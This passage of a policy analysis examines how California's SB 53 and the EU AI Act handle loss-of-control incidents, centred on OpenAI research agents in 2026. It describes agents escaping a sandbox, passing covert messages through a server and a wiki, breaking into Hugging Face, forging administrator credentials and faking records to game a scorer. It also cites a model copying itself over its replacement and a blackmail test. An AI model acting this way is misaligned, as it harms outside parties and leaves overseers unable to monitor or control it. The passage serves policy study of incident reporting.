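SB 53 also gives California no power to stop a model. If a summary described a model that repeatedly disabled its monitors, the Office of Emergency Services could not order the company to switch it off. The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty when a company fails to file a required document, misleads the public, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty is limited to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. The EU's limit for a company of that size would be €15 million. SB 1047 would have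 allowed up to $10 million for a first offence involving a model that cost $100 million to train, and up to $30 million for a repeat.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In early February 2026, weeks after the duty to comply with a published framework took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it was treating as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that the release broke the law.

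The dispute was about safeguards against a misaligned model, one that deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI's framework called for these safeguards in connection with high cyber capability, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had reached that threshold without putting them in place. OpenAI's separate measures to stop customers from misusing the model for hacking would not address the complaint.

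OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the additional safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

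The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and there seems to have been no public penalty or lawsuit over the release. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff may have originally intended the company's reading. Still, a company is in an awkward position when it explains after a release that its written promise was narrower than readers thought, especially if the narrower version depends on an ability it cannot measure well. If a court readily accepted such explanations, the duty to comply would barely constrain companies.

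The Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and an account of how it had classified the model. Under a purely voluntary system, the group could have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise but not of breaking the law. But precise promises are easier to break, so the law may encourage companies to write vaguer ones. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

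### Is transparency enough?

Some supporters of SB 53 also criticised its approach. Anthropic backed the bill, although Amodei considered transparency laws insufficient. The committee also favoured the bill, but called it "very light-touch" and said its penalties were much more lenient than SB 1047's. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it and stay within the law while its models became more dangerous.

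Wiener defended the bill as a way for California to keep its lead in AI and to "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". Anthropic argued in its letter of support that leading companies already published frameworks and test results but might cut back under competitive pressure, and that a legal duty would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by doing so. Even with the law, safety will depend in part on developers taking due care, according to the act's findings.

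Anthropic's argument is good for preventing companies from doing less than they do now, but weaker for loss of control, where current practice is not good enough. Requiring companies to publish the results of biological tests gives outsiders something useful to examine. For misalignment, publication may mainly show how uncertain everyone is. That is worth knowing, but a state that learns of a serious problem also needs a way to respond.

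California's choice in 2025 was probably between SB 53 and no law, since Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill and Congress had passed nothing. SB 53 gave the state a legal basis for asking what companies were doing with unreleased models, which was more than the federal government had after Trump revoked Biden's order. Later legislators could add audits or emergency powers without arguing again over whether loss of control belonged in the law.

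### Biology's part in the history

The history of these bills fits joint inclusion, in which biological misuse and other risks are covered together from the start. SB 1047 covered both weapons and autonomous conduct when Wiener introduced it, and the 2023 outline had already paired malicious use with unintended consequences. California had no earlier testing programme for biology that it could have extended to other risks.

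New evidence about misalignment may have strengthened the case for addressing loss of control in 2025. In its analysis of SB 53, the committee illustrated biological risk with a classroom exercise at MIT, in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It gave more examples for loss of control, including a model that tried to copy itself over its replacement, others that cheated at chess by hacking their opponent, and the test in which Claude threatened blackmail. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about how serious this risk was. But most of these experiments came after SB 1047, so they cannot explain why the bills addressed loss of control in the first place.

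Biology could still have helped win support for a broad bill. Weapons came first in every list of harms, and a voter who read only the press coverage might have thought SB 1047 was entirely about terrorists and hackers. There is little sign that this won over Republicans, who cast eight of the nine Senate votes against the final version and only one vote for it. But Democrats held large majorities in both chambers and did not need Republican votes, so California is a poor test of the bipartisan appeal that was supposed to make biology a good starting point.

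## Incident reporting after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the European Commission was about three weeks from gaining the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on frontier models. Both laws require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. Because the attack involved no weapon or malicious user, it tested how well those duties work for loss of control alone.

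### The attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May, when the company was training several research models it did not plan to release. OpenAI intended many of the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and by 26 May at least one had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused the server to fail. The security team rebuilt it without realising how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed.

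The tests measured hacking ability by having each agent break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers, and its system for monitoring models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

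Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while a few refused. The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version did not.

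TNW reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data to a public page.

Hugging Face gave the first public warning of the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Neither AI law required it to do so. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, after the agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Staff connected the two events the next day, and OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

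OpenAI has since estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after studying this attack, and the next one may look different. METR's independent account is also limited, because it covers only a period that OpenAI chose. That period ended on 13 July, so the account leaves out the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

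### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | Further condition | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
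| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | By definition, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm near that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguable |

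A prosecutor might argue for a looser reading of the second category, but a court would probably reject it because it would make the threshold almost meaningless. On that reading, catastrophic risk materialised as soon as the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so any resulting harm was reportable. The law's definition of catastrophic risk describes both acts, but it ties them to mass casualties or very large losses.

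The third category fits the July attack best, and only the injury requirement excludes it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that amendments had limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. This presumably spared companies from reporting every odd event in a laboratory, but it also excluded serious near misses.

That is a serious omission for loss of control. Models often recognise tests for misalignment, so an agent's behaviour towards real targets is some of the best evidence available of whether it is misaligned. Under the third category, California has a right to that evidence only after someone is hurt.

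The 24-hour deadline for developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, has a similar flaw. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once it has caused an injury. If agents had entered a hospital's network and staff expected patients to come to harm within hours, SB 53 might not require the developer to warn anybody until someone was injured, unless the agents had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

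### Did the deception clause apply?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said in July that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. KQED understood the law to cover only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it said the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation" that OpenAI was running.

Despite both reasons, the incident could still fall under the fourth category, which requires a developer to report qualifying deception even if nobody has been hurt. The exclusion is also narrower than KQED suggested. It covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, whereas OpenAI had designed a test of hacking. KQED pointed out that the company had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment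 or break into another firm.

The exclusion might cover a test in which researchers give a model the chance to disable a monitor and see whether it lies about doing so. If it covered every test, a developer could avoid reporting almost everything that went wrong during evaluation. That would be odd in a law whose reporting form asks whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with reduced safeguards is meant to elicit attempts to get around controls, and that its agents attacked the wrong ones. That reading is possible, but it interprets the words "this behavior" very broadly.

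It is harder to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents in its dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent faked some entries. The fakes METR saw were small trials, though it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. In every case it saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the automated scorer, not human staff.

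OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents were trying to get a better score, and that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. A critic could respond that OpenAI ran the scorer and that its staff relied on the same records to find out what the agents had done, so a false entry could mislead them whatever its purpose. But the law refers to deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests that purpose matters.

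OpenAI's own timeline provides stronger evidence. On 13 July, agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal systems. A forged credential deceives a security control, in this case the developer's own. The legislation does not distinguish between deceiving a security control and misleading the people in charge of a model, though OpenAI might argue that legislators had only the second in mind, since most hacking involves some deception of security controls.

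The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said its models were becoming capable enough that a real loss of control could occur. The company would find it awkward to tell the state that the same events had not materially changed its view of the danger. In its defence, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. This is evidence that customers were safer, but the agents in July ran without that protection.

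On balance, there was a reasonable but inconclusive case for reporting the attack under the fourth category, and KQED was wrong to treat the matter as closed. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded that no AI breakout had clearly met California's standard.

The deadline is uncertain too. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, it had until 4 August to report. But if the relevant event was the deception, the reporting period might have started only when somebody found the forged credentials or faked records. A slower investigation would then give the company a later deadline. The law allows a developer to amend its report, so it could file promptly and add details as it learned more.

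The public cannot easily check what OpenAI did, because the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Members of the public can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

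Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. That gives developers less time than California does, but Fischer and Presta say that both use essentially California's definition of an incident, so developers will be able to leave out much the same incidents.

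### The duty to report in Europe

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for a company to report a doubtful case.

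There were two reasons to doubt that Article 55 covered the July attack. The first was that the attack may not have been a "serious incident". Fischer and Presta point out that it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property, at least on a narrow reading of those terms. The Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

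The Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, sets a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A break-in at another company fits the first category much better than it fits any category in SB 53. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it.

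The other doubt was whether the Act covered the model. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. An internal research model that nobody outside the company can use therefore seems to fall outside the Act's duties, however dangerous it is.

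TNW pointed out this gap in August, since OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was never released. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree about this case in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

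At least two details of the attack could support that conclusion. First, GPT-5.6 Sol took part, and if it was already on the European market, OpenAI could not describe the whole incident as research on an unreleased model. Second, Article 55 requires developers to secure their models and the infrastructure that supports them. TNW reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. If any of those systems also supported a model on the market, the AI Office could treat the intrusion as a security failure affecting that model. OpenAI says that customer data and its products were unaffected, which weakens the second argument.

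Both arguments depend on circumstances that could easily be absent next time. An unreleased model might act alone from a separate research network and could do the same damage. The Code's commitment on incidents covers a model's whole lifecycle, but a company could argue that the Act doesn't regulate the lifecycle of a model it never intends to sell. The lawyers who doubt the Act's reach may therefore be right about the cases that matter most for loss of control, even if Bastians and Herbosch are right about the July incident.

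### Which incidents did OpenAI report?

OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. That is a modest success for the European regime, since the company could have relied on the research exemption and stayed silent. OpenAI's record of reporting other incidents is less clear.

For two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents used an abandoned German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, making roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. TNW, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicted this, saying that OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face but not the wiki.

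The two accounts can both be right only if OpenAI filed a report that Euractiv did not know about. Both outlets seem to have relied on the same comments from the Commission, in which Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have mistaken which report he meant. The report on Hugging Face is well established, unlike the one on the wiki.

Independent researchers disclosed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI was interpreting "serious incident"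 rather narrowly.

That reading may well be lawful. TNW noted that nobody had shown any theft or measurable harm in the wiki case, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. But the agents had found a way to coordinate that their developer neither intended nor noticed, and they used the same kind of message board in the attack on Hugging Face. A report on the harmless incident in the spring would have been more useful to a regulator trying to prevent loss of control than a report on the attack.

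Other developers and governments had similar trouble. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to say publicly that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

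After the wiki disclosure, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment, which it announced in mid-September along with further cases of models taking unexpected actions. This was useful, but OpenAI can change the framework, and it still decides which of its models' actions count as misaligned.

### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office could request information without waiting for developers to decide that an incident was serious. On 29 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Commission had sent formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission did not publish a full list. The requests were the Commission's first confirmed enforcement action against developers of general-purpose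 models.

In October, Virkkunen said the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. These questions address the causes of the July attack more directly than an incident report would, because they also apply to companies that have not yet had an incident or have not noticed one.

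On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office acted because it judged that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the Office was interested in a recent Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

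Virkkunen did not name either company in her speech, and a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The Commission has not announced a penalty. The research exemption could become an obstacle if a company refused to answer questions about an unreleased model. But refusing would be risky for a company with products on the European market, because the Commission can also fine developers for supplying incomplete information.

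The AI Office's requests are the clearest case of the new oversight infrastructure addressing loss of control in a way that older law could not easily have. An ordinary criminal or civil investigation looks into a particular event and defendant. Within a month of gaining its powers, the AI Office could ask the whole industry how it contains its models, without having to show that any of them had caused harm.

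### American officials turned to older laws

American officials had no comparable federal power. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A person who did what the agents did would be an obvious suspect, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the attack would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions if a foreign state had been responsible.

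Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena, according to TNW. State attorneys general can make such demands whether or not a model is on the market or an incident meets a statutory definition. But these demands are slower and draw on less expertise than a good reporting system, since a lawyer who asks for documents has to know roughly what to look for. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but the model was for internal use only. That distinction may determine whether there was any duty to report under the AI Act.

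California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had additional leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 his office had allowed the company to restructure as a for-profit under an agreement that included safety commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reported in September that Bonta had opened an investigation. He said his office was watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights. These laws apply to businesses in general.

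California sued OpenAI on 16 November under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The complaint alleges more than 80 loss-of-control incidents, of which OpenAI had disclosed 27.

If those figures are right, about two-thirds of the incidents had not been disclosed. The figures are still only allegations, and the total depends on what the state counts as loss of control. A company can also keep an incident from the public while reporting it confidentially to the state, as SB 53 allows. Even so, if a reporting law worked well for loss of control, the attorney general would not need a lawsuit to establish the number of incidents.

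The older laws suit the facts better than SB 53's reporting rule does. Under them, the state does not have to prove that anyone was injured, or that the agents deceived OpenAI in a particular way. California's unfair-competition law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it, though the claim does not require one. Courts can order a defendant to stop a public nuisance, whereas SB 53 gives no state agency the power to halt a model. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and a court may take years to decide it.

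Much of the argument is likely to be about what OpenAI could have foreseen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The observations in late May and the alert on 27 June clearly help the state. OpenAI's public account in August also suggests a defence, which is that the company tested the environment before using it and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI also said that the incident should never have occurred, a candid statement that may not help it in court.

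SB 53 may still have helped out of public view, because the confidential summaries of risk from internal use could have shown officials what OpenAI believed about its research models before July. An overly optimistic summary might also become evidence. Nothing public shows that officials used the summaries in this way.

### Where the useful information came from

Most of what the public learned about these incidents came from voluntary disclosure or from outsiders. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information even from METR's report. TNW reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has asked for a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents then did.

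The response to the incident did not depend on tests for biological weapons. METR's investigators studied the agents' reasoning and actions, and security staff reconstructed the intrusion. The AI Office's powers came from a law that covers both weapons and loss of control, but its first questions were about containment, monitoring and evaluation. California's rule nominally covered both dangers, but its criteria were death, injury and very large losses. Those are natural signs of a weapon attack, but they appear late when a system has stopped following instructions.

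A small amendment would have made the July attack clearly reportable in California. The legislature could drop the injury requirement for loss of control and require developers to report any case in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company or defeats the limits on its own environment. To keep the number of reports manageable, it could exclude brief escapes that the developer contained at once and that affected nobody else. An equivalent change in the EU would be harder because it would have to extend the duty to models that have never been placed on the market, which probably means amending the AI Act.
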